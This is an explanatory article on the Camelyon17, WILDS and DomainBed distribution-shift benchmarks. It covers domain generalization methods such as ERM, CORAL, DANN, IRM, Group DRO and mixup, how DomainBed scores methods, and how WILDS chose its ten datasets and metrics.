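# Camelyon17, WILDS and DomainBed: what these distribution-shift benchmarks measure and how results on them are compared

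## Domains, distribution shift and the baseline called ERM

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it is later tested or used on. DomainBed, WILDS and Camelyon17 are all used to measure how well models cope with such shifts. DomainBed is software for running many training methods under equal conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it together with seven image datasets. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, from wildlife photographs to computer code, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (*WILDS*, 2020) mostly adapted from earlier projects. The Python package on WILDS's *get started* page downloads and splits the data and scores the results. Camelyon17, one of the ten WILDS datasets, consists of tissue images from five Dutch hospitals. It is not among DomainBed's original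 seven, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz named medical images from different hospitals as an attractive alternative to the datasets they had.

Koh and colleagues trained a neural network to detect whether there is tumour in the middle of a patch, a 96-by-96-pixel square of a scanned lymph-node slide. The training data were about 300,000 patches from three hospitals. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On other patches from the same slides, the network was right 93.2% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital, which the team used only to choose settings and a stopping point, and 70.3% at a fifth, which they did not use for training or tuning.

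Much of the difference between hospitals' slides is probably in colour, because laboratories stain and scan them differently. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found this *stain variation* to be the main difference between hospitals in similar data.

Each hospital is a *domain*, a group of examples from one source (some papers say "environment" instead). The 93.2% is *in-distribution* accuracy, since it was measured on new data from the training domains. The 70.3% is *out-of-distribution* accuracy. The methods below are meant to close the gap between the two.

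### Training and test data as mixtures

Every example has three parts: an input $x$ (the patch), a label $y$ (tumour or not) and a domain $d$ (the hospital). Koh and colleagues define a domain as a fixed probability distribution $P_d$ over such examples. Drawing from $P_d$ means getting one more patch, with its label, of the sort that hospital $d$ produces. Training data and test data are then two mixtures of the same list of domains:

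$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ add up to one in each mixture. For the tumour detector, three hospitals share all the training weight, and the fifth has all the test weight. Only the weights change in this scheme, not the distributions $P_d$, so a hospital that replaces its scanner would count as a new domain.

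*Domain generalization* is the setting in which the training and test mixtures have no domains in common. The developer trains a model on several domains so that it will do well on a domain for which no data was available. The usual score is average accuracy on the test data. The tumour detector is an example. The task would be hopeless if domains could differ arbitrarily, so benchmark builders choose training and test domains that resemble each other. They also supply several training domains so that the training data includes at least some of the variation between domains.

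In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. Suppose a detector trains on patches from two hospitals, 90% of them from the larger one, and is 95% accurate at the larger hospital and 60% accurate at the smaller one. Its accuracy is 91.5% on the training mixture but drops to 63.5% if the proportions are reversed. The usual score is accuracy on the worst domain, which is 60% in this example. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its domains, so changing the proportions can't push it below the worst domain's accuracy.

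Some real problems combine both kinds of shift. Koh and colleagues treat a WILDS dataset of satellite images as a hybrid because its test years are absent from training but its test regions are present.

In *domain adaptation*, the developer also has inputs from the test domain during training, usually without labels. For example, the fifth hospital might send its slides before any pathologist has marked them. This helps because even unlabelled slides show the new hospital's colours. However, each new test domain needs its own data collection and its own round of training, which Koh and colleagues point out can be infeasible with hundreds of wildlife cameras. Two of the best-known methods, CORAL and DANN, were developed for domain adaptation and later applied to domain generalization, where they can only compare the training domains with one another.

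### Ordinary training

Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's prediction $f(x)$ gets further from the right label. What a developer would like to make small is the expected loss on the distribution that the model will face. That distribution is unknown, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples instead:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

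This is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, credit to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. The formula does not include the domain $d$. ERM pools the patches from all three hospitals, so a hospital that contributes more patches has more influence on the result.

Substituting an average for an expectation makes sense if training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under a distribution shift they do not, and a model may have reached a very low training loss by learning patterns that fail on the test data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can fit the training set by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, and it then fails on a cow on a beach.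 The link between green backgrounds and cows is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training domains but not in others.

Their numerical example shows how much weight ERM can give such a feature. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, with noise of the same variance, and a second measurement $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, is an effect of the target. In one training domain $\sigma^2=10$, and in the other $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both measurements gives $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, while the coefficient of $X_1$ is less than 0.1 in both. These coefficients suit the training domains, where $X_2$ is the more precise predictor. But in a test domain where something else sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by roughly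 a million. The rule "predict $X_1$" has a larger training error, but the change in $X_2$ doesn't affect it.

### What the rival methods assume

A method for domain generalization needs some property that the training domains share with the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that each method assumes a different property and that nobody can test the assumption in advance, including ERM's assumption that nothing changes. The methods are easier to describe if we split a network into a *featurizer* $\phi$, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a *classifier* $w$, which turns the features into a label.

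**CORAL** rests on the assumption that good features have the same distribution in every domain. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, measured the mismatch between two domains with the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of their features, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all entries. Training minimizes the classification loss plus a multiple of this penalty. The classification loss is needed because a featurizer that maps every image to the same point would have zero penalty but be useless. Sun and Saenko compared labelled training data with unlabelled test-domain data. The versions in DomainBed and WILDS compare the training domains with one another and also match the feature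 means. Two domains can have the same means and covariances but differently shaped distributions, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

**DANN**, short for domain-adversarial neural network, makes much the same assumption but does not fix in advance which statistics to compare. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, added a second classifier $c$ that predicts the domain from the features. Training adjusts $c$ to name the domain as accurately as possible, and at the same time adjusts the featurizer to make $c$ fail:

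$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{c}\ \ L_{\text{label}}(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\phi)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. In practice, one extra layer between the featurizer and the domain classifier implements this goal. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradients during backpropagation. If the domain classifier ends up no more accurate than chance on two domains, the features no longer carry information that it can use to tell them apart.

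The theory behind DANN also shows how it can fail. Ganin and colleagues start from a bound, due to Shai Ben-David and others, on the error in the test domain. The bound is the sum of the error in the training domain, a distance between the two domains based on how well a classifier can tell them apart, some terms for limited data, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. Matching features reduces the distance but doesn't guarantee that one classifier can work well on both domains, and nobody can check this without labels from the test domain.

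Both methods also have trouble when the proportions of labels differ between domains. Suppose half the patches at one hospital contain tumours, but only a tenth at another. A feature that detects tumours well should then have different distributions at the two hospitals, and a penalty that makes the distributions equal damages the feature. Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally that the true cause of the label may vary between domains, so matching feature distributions can remove differences that should remain. DomainBed includes a variant, class-conditional DANN, that avoids this problem by comparing features only among examples with the same label.

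**IRM**, invariant risk minimization, is Arjovsky and colleagues' proposal. It allows feature distributions to differ but requires the relation between features and label to stay the same. A single classifier $w$ on top of the features must be the best possible one in every training domain. In the numerical example, only $X_1$ meets this requirement. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, while every regression that uses $X_2$ has coefficients that change with $\sigma^2$.

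Searching for such features directly means solving one optimization problem inside another, so the practical version uses a penalty. Write $R_d(f)$ for the expected loss of model $f$ in domain $d$. Then

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{d}\Big[R_d(f)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

IRM multiplies the model's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the loss's slope with respect to $w$ in each domain. A nonzero slope means that scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in that domain. For linear predictors with convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the slope is zero in every domain if and only if the same classifier is best in all of them. The proof doesn't cover deep networks. The method also needs training domains in which the misleading feature's correlation with the label differs. If cows stand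 on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, IRM can use the difference to detect that the background is unreliable. If the figure were 90% in both, IRM would have no evidence against relying on the grass.

**Group DRO** (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization) looks for no invariant feature. It replaces the average in ERM by a maximum and minimizes the loss of whichever domain is doing worst:

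$$\min_f\ \max_{d}\ R_d(f)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives the worst-group objective by assuming subpopulation shift, in which the test data is a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so limiting the loss on that group limits it on every mixture.

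Large networks can fit every training example, which leaves Group DRO almost no loss to reduce in the worst training group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. When trained to convergence in the standard way, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% test accuracy on their worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

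The assumption behind Group DRO fails in domain generalization because a new hospital is not a mixture of old ones. Arjovsky and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst loss is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the domain losses. In their numerical example, every such weighting gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95, so Group DRO learns the same fragile predictor as ERM.

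**Mixup** changes the training data and keeps the ERM objective. Zhang and colleagues blend two random examples, inputs and labels alike, with a random proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The between-domain version blends two examples from randomly chosen domains. A blend of 70% tumour patch from one hospital and 30% healthy patch from another gets the label "0.7 tumour". This assumes that labels change linearly between images, even when the images come from different sources. The network is also trained on colours that lie between the hospitals' own, which may help if the new hospital's colours lie there too.

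Wang, Li and Kot (2020), in *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup*, tried blending on a harder problem in which the test datasets had entirely new classes. They trained a featurizer on six image datasets and then fitted a simple classifier on its features for each of four others. Average accuracy was 40.3% with plain pooled training, 43.0% with blends of two domains and 44.3% with blends of all six. But blending doesn't separate the differences between images that are due to domain from those that are due to class. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticize this in *FIXED*, along with the noisy examples that random blending can produce. They instead blend features that the network has already made similar across domains, which brings back the assumption behind CORAL and DANN.

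## DomainBed's seven image datasets and its testing procedure

By 2020, readers could not tell from the published papers which of these methods worked best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles and collected the published scores of more than thirty algorithms, but the scores came from different datasets, network sizes and ways of choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. Some papers did not describe how the researchers chose hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out that they had picked whichever did best on the test data.

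Results on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, illustrate how much such conditions matter. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset and reached an average accuracy of 67% by ordinary training of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Three years later Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7%, also by ordinary training. Almost all of those 19 points must come from a better network and training recipe, and a method published in between could have gained some of them even if its central idea contributed nothing. Papers also divided the data differently. Li and colleagues tested on every image of the hidden PACS domain, while *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) followed an older custom for another dataset, VLCS, and split each domain at random into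 70% for training and 30% for testing.

DomainBed runs every algorithm on the same data, with the same network and the same tuning budget. The July 2020 version of the paper compares nine algorithms, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 compares fourteen. Scores differ a little between the two, even for ERM, which averages 67.5% on the Office-Home dataset in the July version and 66.5% in the published one.

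### The seven datasets

| Dataset | What separates the domains | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM accuracy, July 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 3 | 2 | 70,000 | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of rotation | 6 | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0% |
| VLCS | source collection | 4 | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% |
| PACS | drawing style | 4 | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% |
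| Office-Home | style and setting of the picture | 4 | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% |
| DomainNet | kind of image | 6 | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% |
| Terra Incognita | camera location | 4 | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2% |

Each accuracy is an average over the dataset's domains, with each domain held out in turn for testing. The paper also averages the seven datasets' accuracies into a single score, which is 67.0% for ERM. PACS counts as much in this score as DomainNet, which has nearly sixty times as many images.

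The first two datasets are artificial. Both start from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST the digits are red or blue. The colour predicts the label in every domain, but in one domain the correlation is reversed. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain. This shift would not occur in practice, and the dataset is meant only to test whether a model relies on a spurious correlation.

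Rotated MNIST turns the digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. ERM does worst when the held-out angle is at either end of the range (95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75, against about 99% everywhere else), probably because a held-out angle in the middle lies between angles the network has seen. Tilted writing occurs in real scans, and a developer who expected it would add rotated copies of the training images, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule this out because they think it uses too much knowledge of how the test was made. The usual version of the dataset turns the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so each test digit also appears in the training data at some other angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak and divided all 70,000 digits among the six angles instead.

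VLCS combines four existing photo collections: PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. The classes are bird, car, chair, dog and person. The collections differ in how their makers chose and framed the pictures. This kind of shift arises whenever someone trains a model on one set of photographs and uses it on another. But Li and colleagues considered photo-only benchmarks poorly motivated, because photographs are plentiful and a developer could collect enough of them to cover the new domain. They also found the shift small. A network trained on the other three domains did worse than one trained on the hidden domain itself, by an average of 10.0% on VLCS and 20.2% on PACS.

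They built PACS as the harder and better-motivated alternative. It covers seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) with images from two sketch collections, the photo dataset Caltech256 and Google Images. They argued that there may be too few pictures in a given art style to train a good model, however hard someone looks, so the model has to learn from photographs instead.

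PACS doesn't reproduce this scarcity. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 3,929 sketches, 2,344 cartoons, 2,048 paintings and 1,670 photographs, which makes sketches the largest domain. The average gives equal weight to the case where photographs are the unseen domain, which Li and colleagues call the least useful direction. That case is also the easiest. In the July 2020 results, ERM correctly classifies 97.8% of unseen photographs, 88.1% of paintings, 79.1% of sketches and 77.9% of cartoons.

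Office-Home and DomainNet come from research on domain adaptation, but DomainBed gives the methods no unlabelled images from the test domain. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clipart, product pictures without a background and ordinary photographs. It has 15,588 images, or only about 60 per class in each domain. A shift from product pictures to ordinary photographs could easily occur in practice, for example if a shop trained a model on its catalogue and then used it to recognize objects in customers' photographs taken at home. It seems less likely that someone would need to classify clipart but have none to train on.

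Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built DomainNet because the older datasets were too small and many methods had already reached about 90% on one of them. They collected 1.2 million images for five of the six domains (clipart, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches) by typing the names of a category and a domain into image search engines, for example "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing the wrong images, keeping only the 423,500 that two annotators had both accepted. The sixth domain consists of 172,500 doodles by players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*, 500 for each category.

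A domain in DomainNet is roughly whatever a search engine returns for a word, and some domains differ greatly from the others. In the July 2020 results, ERM's accuracy on a domain left out of training is 60.6% for photographs but only 19.2% for infographics and 12.8% for doodles. Guessing among the 345 classes would give about 0.3%, so even the doodle score reflects some transfer. Infographics and doodles pull the six-domain average down to 41.2%, though few developers would use a model to classify doodles without training it on any.

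Terra Incognita has the clearest practical use. Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A study may use hundreds of them, and experts sort the pictures by hand. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, wanted a classifier that could learn from a few pilot locations and then work at all the others. They chose 20 locations at random from one region, the American Southwest, so that the species would stay the same while the surroundings changed. Their network had an error rate of 19.1% on new pictures from the ten locations it was trained on, and 41.0% at nine new locations.

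Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered both error rates, to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the second was still more than twice the first. The change in background is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although some background remains inside the box. Cameras also differ, with some using infrared light and others a white flash. The mix of species varies between locations, but Beery and colleagues found it similar overall in the old and new groups and doubted that it explained the loss. They also tried a domain adaptation method similar to DANN and saw no improvement.

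DomainBed uses only four of the 20 locations, so each network learns from three locations instead of ten. The task is still realistic in kind, but the training data contain much less evidence about how locations vary. The cameras take bursts of up to five pictures at about one per second. Beery and colleagues kept each burst entirely within either the training or the validation data, but DomainBed splits each location's images at random, so almost identical frames can end up in both. The test location is still unseen during training, but accuracy on held-back images from the training locations may be inflated.

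### How DomainBed produces a score

Suppose the dataset is PACS, the method is CORAL and the hidden domain is sketches. The procedure is then as follows.

1. Split every domain at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. For the large networks the learning rate ranges from 0.00001 to about 0.0003 and the batch size from 8 to about 45. CORAL's own penalty weight also varies.
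3. With each combination, train a network on the larger parts of the photo, painting and cartoon domains, which come to about 4,850 images.
4. Choose one of the 20 networks. DomainBed offers three rules for this, and they differ in which domains' images they use.
5. Measure the chosen network's accuracy on the larger part of the sketches, about 3,140 images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with photographs, paintings and cartoons as the hidden domain, and average the four accuracies.
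7. Repeat everything twice more with new splits, new hyperparameters and new starting weights. Report the mean of the three results and its standard error.

The last step repeats the whole random search, whereas the usual practice is to repeat only the training run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wanted to know whether one method beats another merely because of a lucky random search, which they could only learn by repeating the search. Three repetitions still give only a rough estimate of the error. For example, ERM's PACS score in the July version is 85.7% with a standard error of 0.5.

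Giving every method the same number of trials slightly disadvantages methods with more settings. DANN has about half a dozen settings that ERM lacks, such as the strength of the adversarial term and the learning rate of the domain classifier, so 20 random draws cover its possible combinations less thoroughly. In the published version, the authors partly address this by running more than 20 trials, and they found no significant improvement.

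For the five datasets of natural images and drawings, every method starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. DomainBed replaces the network's final layer with a new one for the dataset's classes and trains the whole network further, except for the batch-normalization layers, which rescale features with statistics from the current batch. It freezes these layers because batches from different domains have different statistics. For the two MNIST datasets, every method starts from a small network without pretraining.

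DomainBed also applies standard *data augmentation* to the training images, meaning random changes that leave the label correct. It crops each image at random, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and shifts its colours. It also mirrors some images and turns one in ten grey. If such changes resemble the differences between domains, the network learns to ignore those differences. The MNIST datasets get no augmentation.

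The July 2020 study required training 45,900 networks. The seven datasets offer 31 choices of hidden domain, and running nine algorithms on each, with 20 trials and three repetitions, accounts for 16,740 of those networks. Most of the rest presumably come from one of the three selection rules, which requires training additional networks with a second domain left out. The published study required 58,000 networks.

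Few groups have the resources to repeat all this, so later papers often add one method and copy the other methods' scores. Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp (2021), in *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, found that DomainBed's published code, run with its supplied seeds, did not reproduce the published results because it drew different hyperparameters. They reran the best-performing methods themselves to get a fairer comparison.

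### ERM against the published records

In the July 2020 version's first result, ordinary training beat the best published score on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had collected earlier results.

| Dataset | Best earlier score, July 2020 version | DomainBed's ERM, July 2020 version | Best earlier score, published version | DomainBed's ERM, published version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
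| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% |

They suspected four causes: the larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, the use of all the digits. None was new, but they thought they might be the first to combine all four.

This result compares ERM with standard improvements against scores from other people's papers, some of which used the smaller ResNet-18. DomainBed was meant to replace such unequal comparisons. "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" states that the result doesn't refute earlier work and that some of the competing methods might beat ERM if they had the same improvements. The result does show that the gains in those papers were no larger than what a developer could get from standard improvements.

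The published version measures the effects of two of the four causes, the larger network and data augmentation. Averaged over the five datasets without digits, moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 adds about 5 points and augmentation adds less than 1. The paper gives 3.7 and 0.5, apparently because its averages include the two MNIST datasets, where neither change applies. With augmentation and the smaller network, ERM scores 79.1% on PACS, 75.8% on VLCS and 60.0% on Office-Home. All three are below the best earlier scores, so ERM would not have set a record on any of these datasets without the larger network.

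Augmentation has a small effect on average, but the effect varies widely between datasets. It raises the score on Terra Incognita by about five points with either network and lowers the score on Office-Home by about one. This fits the idea that augmentation helps where it imitates the actual shift, since Terra Incognita's camera locations differ in lighting and colour, but the scores on that dataset are also among the noisiest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that the networks' pretraining had already used augmentation, so the results without it may still include part of its benefit.

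The published version made a narrower claim. A new method called RSC, which repeatedly switches off the features that a network relies on most, had reported 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points more than ERM. ERM now led only on average over the four datasets, with 81.9% against 81.6% for the best competing result on each dataset, averaged. But RSC scored only 85.2% on PACS when run in DomainBed, slightly below ERM. Either RSC's lead depended on conditions in its own paper, or DomainBed's conditions did not suit it. We can't tell which from RSC's two scores alone, but the gap between them is larger than most of the margins in the table.

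### The authors' doubts about the datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether some of these tasks are possible at all. They ask why anyone should expect a neural network trained on photorealistic images to classify cartoons. This slightly overstates the problem in PACS, where a network tested on cartoons has also trained on paintings and sketches, but nothing in that training data guarantees that the features that identify a painted or sketched horse will also identify a cartoon one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are also unsure whether any features distinguish all the digits in Rotated MNIST and stay the same under every rotation. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, although DomainBed's rotations stop well short of that.

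A low score is hard to interpret when the best achievable score is unknown. A better method might improve on ERM's 41.2% on DomainNet, or that score might be close to the best anyone can achieve by learning from the other domains. Li and colleagues had assumed that the upper limit is the accuracy reached by training on the test domain itself, and had treated the gap as the room for improvement. The published DomainBed paper asks whether this is the right limit and leaves the question open. The limit seems too high, because training on the test domain supplies information that a model for unseen domains can never have.

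Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also wrote in July 2020 that some of the datasets in the field do not reflect realistic situations, and they changed "some" to "most" in the published version. They argued that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a small set of cartoons. This argument applies to PACS, and Li and colleagues had already raised the same objection to VLCS. It is weaker for Terra Incognita, where every new camera would need its own labels.

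In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that real problems often come with information about how domains are related, such as place and time, and that the standard setting ignores this information. For example, a biologist knows which cameras are close together, but DomainBed's algorithms only receive images grouped by location.

Besides medical images, they suggested self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic task. DomainBed has since become somewhat more realistic. Ecosyste.ms' *Welcome to DomainBed*, a copy of the project's own description, lists four datasets added to the original seven. Two of them, satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue patches, come from WILDS. According to the description, anyone who wants a place in the WILDS rankings should use the WILDS code instead.

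## WILDS's ten datasets and how it measures a drop in performance

Computer-vision researchers made most of DomainBed's datasets in order to test algorithms. Koh and colleagues looked instead at fields such as ecology, pathology and drug discovery, where distribution shift was already getting in the way of people's work. With help from specialists in those fields, they chose existing datasets and adapted them, usually by dividing the data differently into training and test sets. They had three criteria for including a dataset:

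1. Models trained with ERM must do much worse under the shift than without it.
2. The shift and the metric must match a real use of the model.
3. The training data must come from several domains, with a record of which example belongs to which, so that a method has something to learn from.

A dataset of real photographs can still fail the second criterion. Koh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photos and tested only on night-time ones. Anyone building such a detector for real use would collect both. Koh and colleagues did make some compromises for convenience, though. The best entries in an earlier competition on similar wildlife photos used whole bursts of photos and a separate animal detector. The WILDS baselines classify each photo individually, without the detector.

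The third criterion is broad enough to include both the wildlife dataset, whose training photographs come from 243 cameras, and Camelyon17, which has only three training hospitals.

ERM loses performance on all ten datasets because Koh and colleagues used the first criterion to exclude datasets on which it didn't. The ten drops show that realistic shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do. A developer about to use a model at a new site therefore can't infer from WILDS that a large drop is likely. The paper describes several candidate datasets that failed the criterion, which gives some idea of what the selection removed.

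### The rejected datasets

BDD100K is a large public dataset of driving scenes. Koh and colleagues trained models to name the kinds of object in each picture and generally found no substantial drop in performance under changes of user, weather, time and location. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset when the task was to locate objects or trace their outlines, so whether performance drops depends on the task as well as the shift.

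Customer reviews gave a similar result. Models predicted a review's star rating from its text, and were tested on other product categories and other times for Amazon, and on other users and other times for Yelp. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops, although a company could easily face any of them. WILDS does include Amazon reviews, but it tests models on new reviewers and measures performance on those for whom the model does badly.

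The New York police data failed for a different reason. Under the city's "stop-and-frisk" policy, officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying a weapon. The model had to predict, from what the officer knew beforehand, whether the person had one. Koh and colleagues used about half a million stops from 2009 to 2012, and state that they oppose the policy and any machine-learning version of it. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, and measured its *precision*, the share of flagged people who did have a weapon. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians.

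Although this resembles a subpopulation shift, the cause was not that the model neglected some groups. If it had been, a model trained only on Black pedestrians should have done better on them. Koh and colleagues trained such a model on the same number of stops, and its precision for Black pedestrians was 13.1%. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, gave 7.4% there instead of 7.5%. Lack of data was not the cause either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops.

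Koh and colleagues suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were also only a fifth as likely as white people to have one, which lowers precision even for an equally good model. Better training methods for distribution shift would not remove either cause.

The fourth candidate came from ENCODE-DREAM, a public competition in genomics. The task is to predict where a regulatory protein binds to the genome in a cell type absent from the training data. The metric is *average precision*, which is high when a model ranks true binding sites above other places. For the protein MAX, it was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver cells. However, a model trained on liver cells alone reached only 57.6 on them. That model had less training data, but the liver data are also noisier than most of the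 rest, so part of the 23-point difference is probably not due to the shift.

To avoid relying on a single test cell type, Koh and colleagues also tested each type in turn. MAX's drop shrank to about 5 points (64.9 to 59.6), which was not significant. A second protein, JUND, had a larger drop, from 54.1 to 42.9, but its results were unstable. Models trained and tested on one cell type at a time averaged 62.4 for JUND, well above the 54.1 for models trained on several types and tested on those same types. Either the network was too limited to fit several cell types at once or the inputs lacked some necessary information. Koh and colleagues thought a training method for distribution shift was unlikely to help much with either problem.

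A July 2021 summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives the same two reasons for leaving out datasets: some had no substantial drop, and in others something besides the shift caused the differences in performance. These cases cast doubt on the idea that shifts usually cause large drops. They can't show how often large drops occur, though, because Koh and colleagues did not pick their candidate datasets at random.

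### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Number of domains | Type of shift | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | wildlife photo | species, or "empty" | camera | 323 | domain generalization | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue patch | tumour or not | hospital | 5 | domain generalization | average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | genetic treatment | experimental batch | 51 | domain generalization | average accuracy |
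| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule | results of 128 biological tests | molecular scaffold | 120,084 | domain generalization | average precision, averaged over tests |
| GlobalWheat | photo of a wheat field | boxes around wheat heads | imaging session | 47 | domain generalization | detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | identity mentioned, combined with label | 16 | subpopulation shift | accuracy on the worst group |
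| FMoW | satellite image | type of building or land use | year and region | 16 years, 5 regions | hybrid | accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | wealth index | country, urban or rural | 46 | hybrid | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | product review | 1 to 5 stars | reviewer | 3,920 | hybrid | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | 8,421 | hybrid | accuracy on class and method names |

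A molecular scaffold is a group of molecules with similar structure. A token is a small unit of code, such as a name or a bracket. The four hybrid datasets test a model on new domains, and their metrics also single out part of the test data. For example, PovertyMap tests on new countries and reports performance on urban or rural areas, whichever is worse.

The first version of WILDS, in 2020, had seven datasets. Koh and colleagues later added RxRx1, GlobalWheat and Py150 and changed some of the original seven. They cut Amazon from 1.4 million reviews to about 540,000 and removed some iWildCam photos that were taken indoors or had people in the background. Scores from the first version are therefore not always comparable with later ones. The paper gives two figures for the number of Amazon reviewers in the training set, 5,008 in the main text and 1,252 in the appendix. The table uses the appendix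 figure, which is consistent with the number of reviews given there. The larger figure is probably left over from the first version.

### Why the metrics differ

Average accuracy suits Camelyon17 and RxRx1, where the classes are balanced or nearly so. In iWildCam, 34% of the photos contain no animal and a few species account for many of the others, so a model can have high accuracy while missing most rare species. Those are often the ones that conservationists most need to monitor. Koh and colleagues therefore compute an F1 score for each species from its precision $P$ and its recall $R$, the share of that species' photos that the model finds:

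$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Macro F1* is the plain average of these scores, so a species with ten photos counts as much as one with thousands. The size of the drop depends heavily on the metric. ERM's macro F1 falls from 47.0 on new photos from the training cameras to 31.0 on photos from new cameras, but its accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

OGB-MolPCBA is even less balanced. Only 1.4% of its test results are positive, so a model that always predicted "negative" would be right 98.6% of the time but would score poorly on average precision.

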